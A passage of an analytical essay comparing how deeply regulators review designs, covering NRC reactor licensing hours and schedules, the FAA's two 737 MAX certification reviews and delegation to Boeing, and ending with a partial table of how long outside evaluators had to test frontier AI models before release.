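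They trace this to how they organised the work. Each branch reviewed its own part of the application, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant. Their example is the chapter on electric power. NuScale's was the first design that did not need a safety-grade electricity supply, so an engineer could not tell how closely to examine that chapter until colleagues had finished several others. An engineer who followed the usual approach could spend many hours on equipment that the reactor did not need in an accident. The time records were also imperfect. Late in the review, managers began closing the billing codes for finished sections so that staff would not charge NuScale for more time by mistake.

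NRC staff dispute that the reviewers caused most of the extra work. They say NuScale applied with an incomplete design and kept changing it. In December 2016 the company had not finished the required piping design or started some of the related analyses, and it had not yet tested a new emergency cooling valve. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues during the review. Each substantial change to the design required the staff to examine new information and sometimes repeat their own calculations.

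At least one of these issues was plainly about safety, so the hours spent settling it are hard to describe as paperwork. Boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction stopped. The staff list the possibility that, after NuScale's emergency cooling system came on, the boron would spread unevenly and the chain reaction would restart.

### Checking a changing design

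The disagreement depends on whether the quality of applications has stayed roughly constant. The Nuclear Energy Institute openly assumes it has, because companies copy earlier successful applications and follow NRC-approved quality programmes. If that is right, a rise in hours must come from the reviewers. The NRC has long taken the opposite view. The agency's 2015 blog post *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* attributes the cost of a review to the quality and maturity of the applicant's information.

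The record supports the NRC on this point. In December 2013 the agency refused to accept the first application for the APR1400, a Korean design, because it was incomplete, and the applicants took a year to improve it. In the two most expensive reviews in the table, the applicants kept revising their work. AREVA changed the EPR to match the plants overseas, and it often gave inadequate answers that led to further questions. Mitsubishi submitted 163 technical reports in support of the US-APWR, 116 of them after the first year of the review. It also replaced its method for analysing earthquakes, which changed the layout of the plant and delayed the review more than anything else before the slowdown.

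In *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization*, Gilbert, White and Greenwald (2021) blame long reviews on inefficiency by both the NRC and applicants, rather than on risk. They write for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing, so it is notable that they also blame applicants.

If the NRC is right about the cause, however, hours are a less reliable measure of depth. A reviewer who reads a chapter and then has to read a new version of it works twice as many hours but has still checked only one design. Some of the second reading is useful, because a change can introduce a new fault, but much of it only gets the reviewer back to where they were. The $90.6 million for the EPR would then partly reflect how often AREVA changed the design, and it would not show that the NRC examined the EPR nearly four times as deeply as the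 System 80+.

The institute counts dollars, questions and audits, and the NRC describes its difficulties with applicants, but neither reports how many hours led to a change in a reactor or how serious the corrected faults were. In June 2021 the institute nevertheless asked the NRC to aim for reviews that cost less than $10 million and take under two years. At that year's hourly rate, $10 million would pay for about 33,000 hours, roughly an eighth of what NuScale's review took. The NRC answered that it would estimate the hours for each application separately, since designs differ in complexity and maturity. Without a record of which hours found the faults, nobody can say whether the other seven-eighths of the hours spent on NuScale were wasted.

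Hours can also fall for a good reason. Westinghouse based the AP1000 on its AP600, and the NRC assigned reviewers from the earlier project to the new one wherever it could. They reused conclusions that still applied and concentrated on what had changed. Before the review began, the staff predicted that it would need significantly fewer resources than the AP600's, and afterwards they considered the prediction correct. The AP1000's original safety review took 27 months, compared with 69 for the AP600's. Many of the AP1000's reviewers already knew how the reactor worked when they started, so ranking the two reviews by staff-hours would make the AP1000's seem less deep than it was.

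## The case for judging a review by what reviewers knew and tested

The AP1000's reviewers could work faster because they began with knowledge that other reviewers have to acquire. Some people conclude that one should judge a review directly by what its reviewers know. In their view, months and staff-hours add little depth unless people who understand the product see the right information and can test it for themselves.

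Their main evidence is the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA doesn't bill for certification, but it has published total staff-hours for two reviews of the aircraft. In the first, it approved a design whose flight-control software later contributed to two crashes, and in the second it examined the repair.

### The first review of the 737 MAX

The FAA's deputy head, Elwell (2019), told Congress in *FAA Aviation Certification* that the review lasted a little over five years, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to March 2017, and took FAA safety engineers and test pilots 110,000 hours. If an FAA employee has as much time for technical work as an NRC employee, about 1,420 hours a year, that equals 15 people working only on the review throughout that period.

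Elwell also testified that these staff "flew or supported" 297 test flights. He had been more exact that March, telling a Senate hearing that the FAA took part in 133 of the 297, according to Aviation Today (2019). Some of those flights tested the software at issue, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Elwell's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), his testimony to a House committee that May, adds that the FAA was directly involved in the safety review of MCAS.

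MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too high. The original version relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. FAA (2020), the agency's summary of the second review, explains what could happen if the sensor failed:

1. The sensor wrongly reported a high angle, and MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
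2. The pilots used an electric switch to move the stabiliser back. When they released the switch, MCAS reset.
3. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again because the sensor still reported a high angle.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. After several commands it had moved so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevator, the tail's other control surface, alone.

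### Who understood MCAS

Boeing first intended MCAS only for extreme manoeuvres and later extended it to lower speeds, within normal flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated who at the FAA knew about the extension. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA pilots test-flying the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew. Boeing had also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its significance. Key people at the agency still did not understand when MCAS would activate, or how dangerous it would be if it activated repeatedly by mistake.

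The change was therefore known inside the FAA, but the agency's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, in October 2018. Boeing's written safety assessment did not help, because it left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. When FAA staff reviewed the paperwork after the crash, they concluded that an independent reviewer "would not have been able to fully understand how MCAS worked" from the assessment.

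This counts against measuring depth in staff-hours. If the FAA had assigned ten more engineers to read the assessment, they still would not have found the assumptions missing from it.

But if someone had had the time and a reason to be suspicious, those engineers could have asked Boeing in 2016 the detailed questions about MCAS that FAA staff asked at a series of meetings in January 2019. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers, and the inspector general considered its resources limited. The engineers may well have known too little because they had too little time. The 110,000 hours don't show whether that is true, because the FAA has not said how many of them went to MCAS.

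The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, also found fault with both Boeing and the FAA. According to Arnold's *FAA calls for changes to how new planes are certified*, the panel's findings show that the FAA needs to spend more time on human factors, meaning how pilots perceive and respond to what the aircraft does. That means more hours on a particular subject, presumably from people trained in it. Even those hours might not have been enough on their own, because the inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

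The harshest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff after an 18-month investigation in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It blames Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's managers for a lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

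The committee's document is the work of one party's staff, but the nonpartisan DOT Office of Inspector General agrees on the main point. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS had resulted anyway. Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA by then, told senators that Boeing's information was "incomplete and fragmented" and admitted that the FAA had made mistakes in its oversight (FreightWaves, *Senators blast FAA 'stonewalling' 737 MAX investigation*). A regulator can evidently complete every required step without understanding the product, so a list of completed steps is weak evidence of depth.

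### Delegation in practice

The FAA aims to keep the riskiest findings for its own staff and delegate the rest. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

Elwell gave Congress an even higher figure for the system in general, about 94%, but it covers only analysis and testing. He described the delegated work as lower-risk and routine, and said that the FAA sets the standards and makes all the key decisions. MCAS was neither low-risk nor routine, so the choice of which work to delegate must have been wrong in this case.

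According to the inspector general, the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Keeping a larger share of the certification work might not have helped. If the FAA had kept 30% instead of 13%, it would presumably have chosen the extra items from Boeing's account of what mattered.

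If knowledge is what counts, there is also a serious argument for delegation, because Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft better than anyone at the FAA can. Elwell defended the system partly on these grounds, saying that it lets the agency draw on industry expertise and concentrate its own staff on important safety matters. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, roughly 32 for every person in the office overseeing them.

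The people who know the most may not be free to act on what they know. The inspector general concluded that the arrangement at Boeing did not give these employees enough independence, and cited documented cases in which managers pressed them to approve something without enough time to review it. Some employees also had conflicting jobs, assessing compliance for the FAA while finalising design details for Boeing. Whistleblowers told Senate Commerce Committee staff that engineers with specific expertise had not been listened to during the certification of the 737 MAX and the 787.

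In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $1.2 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other things, undue pressure on such employees. The problem continued after the settlement. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA was slow to resolve allegations of undue pressure. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in May 2025 and has since let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. These certificates cover individual aircraft rather than the design, and Boeing could not issue them for the MAX after 2019.

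A delegated finding can still add depth. An experienced Boeing engineer who is free to refuse approval may catch a fault that a newly hired FAA engineer would miss. But outsiders usually can't tell whether the engineer had that freedom, so they have good reason to give the finding less weight than one the FAA made itself.

### The second review

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. In its summary, the FAA gave the length of the review as more than 22 months, probably counting from January 2019, when Boeing submitted its plan for new MCAS software. This time the FAA delegated none of the findings on the MCAS-related design changes.

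Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS should activate and reset. As testing went on, the FAA widened the review to the whole system that moves the stabiliser, of which MCAS is one function. Boeing and FAA staff then went through that system's safety analysis and found a fault that had not caused either crash. In extremely rare circumstances, a flight control computer could fail and drive the stabiliser the wrong way, and the aircraft's safety would depend on the pilots reacting in time.

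Boeing responded by running the aircraft's two flight control computers at the same time, with a monitor that compares their commands and shuts down erroneous ones. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), initial tests of how this software handled failures ended in November 2019, and the final evaluation ended in August 2020. The FAA also audited how Boeing had developed the software and tested the workload of crews from four airlines.

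This discovery is the best evidence that the second review went deeper than the first. Reviewers examined how the parts of the system worked together, found a danger that no accident had exposed, and got the design changed. The discovery doesn't show, however, that the extra depth was worth having. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, correct reset criteria alone would have made MCAS safe, and the other requirements grew as investigators looked into how everyone had missed the danger.

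The comparison is also unfair to the first review. By 2019 the FAA could use flight data and wreckage from two crashes to decide where to look. In 2016, without that evidence, its engineers had to choose which of the aircraft's many systems to examine closely.

### Checking the hours

The FAA says the second review took more than 60,000 hours and that more than 40 of its staff worked on it full time. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. AVweb quotes the FAA's preliminary version from August 2020, which gives the same hours and staff but a length of more than 18 months. Dividing the hours among the staff gives

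60,000 hours ÷ 40 people = 1,500 hours each.

A full-time employee is paid for 3,120 hours over 18 months, so 1,500 hours is about half. Allowing for leave, training and administration as the NRC does leaves about 2,130 hours, and 1,500 is still only 70% of that. Perhaps many of the 40 people joined late or left early, or the true total was well above 60,000 hours.

The second explanation is probably at least partly right. The FAA gave the same figure in November, after another three or four months in which it finished evaluating the software, completed an audit and reviewed Boeing's final documents. So 60,000 hours is best treated as a minimum. If 40 people had worked full time for 22 months, they would have put in about 104,000 hours by the NRC's measure, nearly as many as the entire first review took.

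The FAA has also published the hours it spent on the Boeing 787, an entirely new type. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* reports that Boeing applied on 28 March 2003 and that FAA technical experts worked more than 200,000 hours. The FAA presented the certificate on 26 August 2011, according to Boeing (2011).

| | Boeing 787 | 737 MAX, first review | 737 MAX, second review |
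|---|---|---|---|
| What the FAA reviewed | A new type | Changes to an existing type | Flight-control changes, with related displays, procedures and training |
| Calendar duration | 101 months | 62 months | 20 months |
| FAA staff-hours | over 200,000 | 110,000 | over 60,000 |
| FAA staff-hours per month | about 2,000 | about 1,800 | about 3,000 |
| FAA's part in testing | Flew about 25% of 4,645 flight hours | Took part in 133 of 297 flights | Tested for about 50 hours; analysed over 4,000 hours of company tests |

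The second MAX review covered far less of the aircraft, so the hours spent on each item must have risen sharply, even though the review looks the shallowest of the three by calendar duration or total hours. If the FAA spent a quarter of its first review on flight controls, which is a generous guess, that came to 27,500 hours, and the second review took more than twice as many. If the real share was 5%, the second review took about 11 times as many hours as the first spent on flight controls.

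Boeing's work grew as well. *Massive effort to re-certify 737 MAX* (Thomas, 2020) reports 391,000 hours of engineering and software work, 1,847 hours in simulators and 3,000 hours of flight. It doesn't divide these between Boeing and the regulators, but the engineering hours must be mostly Boeing's, since they are more than six times the FAA's published total. The flight and simulator hours add up to 4,847, which fits the "more than 4,000 hours" of company testing that the FAA says it analysed. For comparison, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that the test programme for the 737-10, the largest MAX, took just over 2,060 flight hours.

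The last row of the table counts against judging a review by how much testing the regulator did itself. In the second MAX review, the FAA's own tests amounted to only about 1% of the company's, and the certification flights took three days (FAA, 2021). In the first review, FAA staff were involved in 45% of the test flights, but the agency still misunderstood MCAS.

The amount of testing evidently mattered less than what the tests could reveal. A flight with working sensors does not show what happens when one fails. By 2020 the FAA knew which failures to look for, and 50 hours of tests aimed at them could reveal more than hundreds of hours of ordinary flying.

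The 787 also shows the risk of relying on totals. Less than two years after the FAA finished its 200,000 hours of work, a lithium battery fire led the agency and Boeing to review the design together. They concluded that the aircraft was safe and its design sound, according to AVweb's *Boeing's Stretched 787 Certified*. Nobody could have told from the 200,000 hours how well the reviewers understood the battery, though one battery problem does not make the original review shallow.

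### Tools for checking a new kind of reactor

A regulator sometimes has to build the means to test a claim, as the NRC did with the AP600 reactor. Westinghouse had to show that, in an accident, enough water would flow to cool the reactor without pumps. Engineers check this kind of claim with a thermal-hydraulic code, a computer program that calculates the flow, pressure and temperature of the water and steam.

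A code that works for a plant with powerful pumps may not be accurate for one without them. Natural circulation comes from small differences in height and density, so an error that would hardly matter in a plant with pumps can change the answer. Engineers therefore need to check the calculations against experiments. NRC staff wrote in their 2016 account of the agency's certifications that the AP600 required extensive work to develop such codes, as well as the extra confirmatory testing.

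This work remained useful after the AP600 review ended. Before applying for the AP1000, Westinghouse asked the NRC whether the AP600's tests and codes would be valid for the larger reactor. The staff spent several months working out which conclusions still applied and which needed more review, including some of the code analysis. For the ESBWR, another design with passive safety systems, the staff began adapting the NRC's own code, TRACE, before the application arrived. A reviewer who has a working model on the first day can test an applicant's claim much sooner, but the hours spent building it may not be counted toward that review.

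The staff's account doesn't identify the AP600 test facilities or give the results, so it doesn't show whether the tests uncovered a mistake by Westinghouse. The tests would have made the review deeper even if they found nothing wrong, because they gave the NRC evidence that Westinghouse did not control and that could have contradicted the company.

### Signs that outsiders could check

The obvious objection to judging a review by knowledge and independence is that any agency can claim both, whereas somebody can at least check dates and staff-hours. In May 2019, two months after the FAA grounded the MAX, Elwell still described the agency's certification processes as extensive and well established.

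Even tests by the regulator may be less independent than they look. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests during the second MAX review. The tests were meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged in the first review.

Other countries' regulators made their own decisions about the aircraft. EASA, the European regulator, conducted an extended design review, which it describes in a report available from the UK CAA. But the FAA notes that they all examined the same data from Boeing. Several regulators reading the same data may catch a mistake in the reasoning, but they are all likely to miss something the data leaves out.

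Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what reviewers knew. After a crash, investigators ask who understood the system that failed, and they usually find that too few people did. Nobody asks this about the systems that worked, which the FAA may have understood no better. Judging reviews by knowledge therefore requires evidence recorded before approval, when nobody knows which part will fail.

One such sign is the share of safety claims that reviewers checked independently. The regulator could list the claims in the safety case and record whether its staff accepted each one from the applicant, read the evidence, repeated the calculation or ran a test. This would be more informative than the 87% figure, which does not distinguish a claim about MCAS from one about a reading light. The regulator could also give more weight to claims where an error would destroy the aircraft. But it would have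 to choose the weights itself, because MCAS would have received a low weight based on Boeing's account.

Checking a random sample of the remaining claims would give partial protection. If one of 200 delegated findings is bad, reviewers who check 20 have a 10% chance of picking it. If five are bad, the chance of picking at least one is about 41%. Random checks are therefore better at exposing a generally careless applicant than a single mistake like MCAS, and they work only if the reviewer can recognise the fault from the evidence provided.

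Another sign is whether the reviewers' findings changed the design. Simply counting the changes would mislead, because the number also depends on how good the design was to begin with. A more useful record would list who found each fault, how serious it was and what the applicant did about it. It would show that Boeing and the FAA together found the flight control computer failure in the second MAX review, and that Boeing itself found the anti-ice flaw in the MAX 7.

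The regulator could also record when each specialist learned of a design change. For MCAS, that record would have been the most useful evidence, because the test pilots knew the system had been expanded to operate at lower speeds but key colleagues did not understand the change. A log showing that nobody had reassessed the risk since the expansion would have exposed the gap before the FAA approved the aircraft. The inspector general recommended a similar process, in which manufacturers would notify the FAA of any change to their safety assessments.

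Reviewers' experience is easy to document, but it can conflict with independence. The member list in the FAA's *Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team Report* shows that Boeing's deputy chief project engineer for the 787 co-chaired the team that reviewed the design after the battery fire. He must have known the aircraft extremely well, but he was reviewing his own company's work. For the second MAX review, the FAA set up a Technical Advisory Board of experts from the Air Force, NASA, a Transportation Department research centre and the FAA, none of whom had worked on the original certification. They had no earlier decision to defend, but they had to learn the aircraft first. If an agency published both its reviewers' relevant experience and their past work on the product, outsiders could judge whether the team as a whole had enough experience and independence.

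## Whether faster reactor reviews also meant less work

In 2016 NRC staff allowed 42 months for the safety review of a large reactor of a familiar design. Between 2023 and 2025 they finished safety reviews of three smaller or less familiar designs in 18 to 22 months each. The shorter reviews may have gone just as deep if the staff did the same work in less time, but if they did less work, the depth depends on what they left out.

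A review can become shorter because the agency puts more people on it at once, or because the application spends less time waiting for someone to pick it up. Neither change reduces the hours of checking. The agency can also do some of the work before the application arrives, which lowers the hours recorded for the review but not the total. Finally, it can decide fewer questions, which does reduce the work, although this may be harmless if the staff have already answered the omitted questions or will answer them in time.

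### Three recent reviews

Kairos Power's Hermes is a 35-megawatt test reactor in Tennessee, cooled by molten salt. TerraPower's Kemmerer, in Wyoming, is a full-size power plant with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Both companies applied for construction permits, which let them build but not operate. NuScale sought a standard design approval for the US460, its second design. The NRC staff issue this approval themselves, without the rulemaking that a design certification requires.

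| | Hermes | US460 | Kemmerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned review | 21 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| Actual safety review | 18 months | 22 months | 18 months |
| Effort | About 1,500 staff-hours planned for the hearing | "Under budget" | 27,000 staff-hours and $4 million of contractor work planned; safety review 11% under budget, environmental review 25% under |
| Work before or alongside the review | Talks from March 2018; 11 reports on single topics; 4 early audits | Check of the draft application in 2022; earlier review of the US600 | Check of the draft application; 13 reports on single topics |
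| Audits during the review | General and environmental | At least one, on changes and RAIs | Safety and environmental |

NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) gives the planned effort for Kemmerer. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports the savings and attributes the review results to the NRC. The phrase "under budget" for the US460 comes from an NRC statement quoted by the American Public Power Association, and nobody can convert it into hours without knowing the budget.

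Counts of requests for additional information (RAIs) would not reliably measure reviewer effort either. In the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the staff credit "extensive use of audits" for part of the Kemmerer review's speed, and describe TerraPower answering questions in audit meetings as well as in formal correspondence. A low number of RAIs could therefore mean that reviewers asked more of their questions in audit meetings. Fees would also be hard to compare, because the reduced rate for advanced reactors, $148 an hour instead of $318, took effect about two months before the staff finished Kemmerer's safety evaluation.

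### Kemmerer against its own plan

The NRC accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024 and planned to finish the safety evaluation in August 2026. The staff moved the date up to June 2026 in a February 2025 letter, *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status*. In July they moved it up again, to the end of December 2025. They finished in late November, and the Commission approved the permit on 4 March 2026.

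The safety review thus took a third less time than planned, but only 11% less of the budget. If the budget is a fair guide to effort, the work done per month rose by about a third:

0.89 ÷ (18 ÷ 27) ≈ 1.34.

The estimate of 27,000 hours covers the safety and environmental reviews together. Savings of 11% on one and 25% on the other would put the total between about 20,000 and 24,000 hours. Over 18 months, that equals the work of 10 or 11 people assigned only to Kemmerer, compared with 8 or 9 in the plan. These figures are approximate because the NRC issued a further resource estimate in November 2024 and its savings percentages may refer to dollars rather than hours.

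One might conclude that the NRC sped up the review by adding people. The milestones suggest another explanation. The original plan had three:

- a draft evaluation in March 2025, with the gaps in TerraPower's information identified
- an advanced version in November 2025, when managers, lawyers and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would begin their reviews
- the final version in August 2026

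The staff finished the draft in February 2025, at most a month early. They issued the final version in the month they had planned to complete the advanced one. Nearly all of the nine months saved came from the last stage. The engineers had almost as long as the original plan gave them, losing perhaps a month or two because the committee began its meetings in early October.

Finan (2025) explains in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* how the NRC shortened that stage. Managers, lawyers and the committee had previously worked one after another, which sometimes took about a third of the schedule. For Kemmerer, they worked in parallel while the staff finished the evaluation. Removing nine months in which few engineers were busy raises the average effort per month even if nobody joins the team.

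The NRC as a whole was also losing staff. According to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, it hired 117 people in the year to September 2025 and lost 290. In the last six months of that period, it hired 12 and lost 175. Managers could still have moved people to Kemmerer from other projects.

Less waiting is therefore the best explanation for why Kemmerer beat its schedule, but the staff also cut some checking. They sent the NRC's lawyers the chapters they judged to pose the greatest legal risk and marked others as needing no legal review. They had used a similar process for the US460. This may explain part of the 11% saving, though it would have reduced legal checking more than engineering checking.

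### Kemmerer against an older certification

The result is quite different when Kemmerer is compared with the first NuScale review instead of its own plan. NuScale's certification took 41 months and about 257,000 staff-hours, while Kemmerer took less than half the time and less than a tenth of the hours. At the full 2025 rate, even the original plan for Kemmerer would have cost about $12.6 million including contractors, while NuScale paid about $70 million.

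Shorter waits can't explain a 90% drop in hours. Some of the missing work was done elsewhere. TerraPower submitted 13 topical reports, each to get NRC approval for its approach to a single subject, and the staff reviewed them alongside the application. The staff's schedule letter lists these reports as other work competing for their time, so the 27,000 hours probably exclude the time spent on them. The staff-hours also exclude contractors' work. If contractors' time cost as much as the NRC's, $4 million would buy about 12,600 hours, but NuScale's total excludes contractors too.

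The main reason is scope. Unlike an applicant for certification, TerraPower needed only to show that its preliminary design was good enough to start building. It did not ask the NRC to approve particular features with the permit, as it could have, so the staff "did not make any findings on the safety of any" design feature or specification. They gave only a summary review to the part of the plant that generates electricity, because it is separate from the reactor and contains no safety equipment.

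The staff left some large questions for the operating licence. TerraPower's safety case rests on a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. The version in the permit application covered failures inside the plant, such as a faulty pump, but not yet earthquakes, fires, internal floods or high winds. For earthquakes, the staff instead examined how TerraPower classified its equipment and what radiation dose people might receive if several items failed together.

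The total hours needed to approve the design will be known only after the operating-licence review. Adding that review's hours to Kemmerer's could bring the total much closer to a certification's, or the sodium reactor might still need far fewer. The figures so far show only that the NRC did less work before allowing construction.

### Hermes, the US460 and the value of earlier work

NRC staff said their talks with Kairos before the Hermes application had let them set a "shortened review schedule of 21 months". Those talks began in March 2018, 44 months before the staff accepted the application in November 2021. The staff completed the safety evaluation 18 months after accepting the application, more than five years after the talks began.

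The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2023) lists 11 topical reports that Kairos had submitted. Eight were used directly in the Hermes application, on subjects such as the coolant, the fuel and how to calculate a radioactive release. The staff also carried out four audits before the application, including one of the draft safety report.

Scope also mattered, because Hermes is a test reactor with one twenty-fourth of Kemmerer's thermal power, and many rules for power reactors don't apply to it. The NRC again approved no design features. The speed of the Hermes safety review also slightly overstates the speed of the whole review, because the environmental statement didn't come out until August 2023, nearly 21 months after acceptance.

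The NRC estimated the hours for the main Hermes review in a December 2021 letter. The 1,500 hours in the table come from a later NRC letter and cover only the mandatory hearing, so they can't show whether the safety review took less work than planned.

The follow-up plant, Hermes 2, which has two reactors similar to the first, is better evidence about effort. Nuclear Engineering International quotes an NRC director as saying that the staff finished nearly four months early and used "about 60% fewer resources than expected". She attributed this to insights from the previous review. The Breakthrough Institute's *A Milestone for Clean Energy and the NRC* also credits keeping a core team together from one Kairos application to the next. Effort clearly fell, at least against the plan. As with the AP1000, it could fall without much loss of depth because the reviewers already knew most of the design.

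The US460 is also based in part on an earlier design, NuScale's US600. The time from acceptance of the application to the final safety report fell from 41 months for the US600 to 22 for the US460. The time from filing to the final report fell less sharply, from 44 months to 29, because the NRC took about seven months, instead of the usual two, to accept the second application.

Preparation explains some of that difference between the two NuScale reviews. In NRC (2022), the staff describe checking the draft US460 application for missing information and for issues that might complicate the review. But preparation can't explain all of it, since NuScale had also talked to the staff for eight years before filing its first application. It mattered more that the staff could now compare the new design with a certified one. Having one advisory committee review instead of two also removed some waiting.

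NuScale's second review finished only two months ahead of its 24-month schedule, so nearly all the reduction in time was planned. "Under budget" likewise compares the work with a plan that assumed the staff would reuse what they knew. Reuse probably reduced the work, but without the hours worked, it is unclear by how much, or whether the staff examined the new features as closely as they had the old ones.

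### The 18-month limit

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed a reform of the NRC. According to its acting reactor director, the agency now aims to decide on new advanced reactors "in no more than 18 months" (NRC, 2025). The NRC says Kemmerer's technical review took less than 18 months, but the decision came more than 21 months after the application was accepted and 23 months after it was filed. Kemmerer therefore missed the goal if the 18 months must include the decision. The staff considered the application outside the order's scope, although they cited the order when they shortened the schedule in July 2025.

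The NRC scheduled less time for later applications. It planned 18 months for Long Mott, a Texas plant using X-energy's reactor, and 17 for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. Finan notes that these schedules exclude the Commission's final review. Even the streamlined hearing process is meant to take about eight weeks, so the staff would have to finish in about 16 months for a decision to come within 18.

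In June 2025, the NRC changed its general targets to reduce both the time and the resources that reviews take. It cut its standard schedules by an average of about 47%. For 80% of licensing actions, it also aimed to keep both the schedule and the resources at least 15% below the new standard or the historical average, whichever was shorter.

Kemmerer's staff finished 11% below an estimate they made before the order. Future budget figures will be harder to interpret if managers begin by taking 15% off the usual hours, because a team that stays exactly within its budget will already have done less work than its predecessors. The cut might remove duplicated reading or useful checks. NRC staff cut 500 hours from the estimates for two licensing actions by matching the planned effort to the risk, which is a sensible approach provided the staff understand the risks well enough before they start.

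### Whether the reviews stayed rigorous

The NRC maintains that its faster reviews were still rigorous. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the Kemmerer decision "grounded in a rigorous and independent safety review" (NRC (2026)), and the staff wrote that selective legal review had saved time "without shortcutting any safety aspects". Finan, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, says that the agency shortened its reviews without changing their substance. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute made a similar point to Nuclear News in *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). Both organisations favour faster licensing, so their approval is weaker evidence than the reviewers' findings.

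The best evidence that the staff could still change the safety case late in a short review concerns earthquakes. After the staff asked questions, TerraPower changed how it classified equipment for seismic protection and how it would treat some of that equipment, including pipes containing sodium.

The advisory committee also supported the permit, but its letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, contains much of the evidence for doubting how far the review went. Designs for earlier sodium reactors had to allow for an accident in which the fuel melts and rearranges itself, causing a surge in power. TerraPower intends to show that this is too unlikely to consider, and the committee will examine that argument at the operating-licence stage. The committee also found that the preliminary safety report did not discuss the uncertainties or safety margins in some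 complex calculations, and it called the heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt "one of the least mature elements of the plant".

The timing is another reason for doubt. In February 2025 the staff listed five technical subjects on which they needed more information. A second NRC letter on the review's status shows that in July all five were still unresolved and the staff had added a sixth. Yet they brought the deadline forward by six months. Some of these subjects, including whether materials would withstand the conditions inside the plant, were not fully settled when the staff finished. The staff proposed permit conditions that include a full assessment of how materials could degrade, due by the end of 2026, and annual reports on related research. They call these conditions confirmatory and say they did not need the results to approve construction.

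The advisory committee had little time with the complete application. TerraPower submitted a revised safety report on 3 October 2025, and the committee's first meeting on the permit began five days later. The committee spent five days in subcommittee meetings, compared with seven for the much smaller Hermes reactor. On 19 November, three days after the committee signed its letter, TerraPower replaced parts of two chapters. But the committee already knew the design, having written letters on four of the topical reports since June 2024, and the late changes may have been minor.

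None of this shows that the NRC missed a fault. The law lets it postpone questions that the applicant can reasonably answer later, and engineers can't analyse a final design before it exists. But postponing a question can weaken the review even if the staff eventually answer it thoroughly. TerraPower expects to complete construction by February 2031, and much of the plant may be standing when the staff judge the final design. They could still demand changes or refuse a licence, but a change that would have meant new drawings in 2025 might by then mean taking apart finished equipment.

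## How much time, staff and computing frontier AI reviews receive

Outside evaluators usually have days or weeks to test a frontier AI model before its developer releases it, while even the NRC's fastest recent reactor reviews took about a year and a half. Developers and evaluators have published the length of some of these testing periods, but they much less often publish how many people, hours and computing resources the tests used.

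### Disclosed evaluation windows

Most of the windows in the table come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes evaluators' reports and developers' system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a new model. miclchen used an AI model to help prepare the compilation, spot-checked it, and asks readers who need verified information to check the originals. The window for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

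This section covers AISI and Apollo Research again, along with three other evaluators. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how much AI models can do unaided. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on catastrophic biological risks. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Evaluation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
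| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
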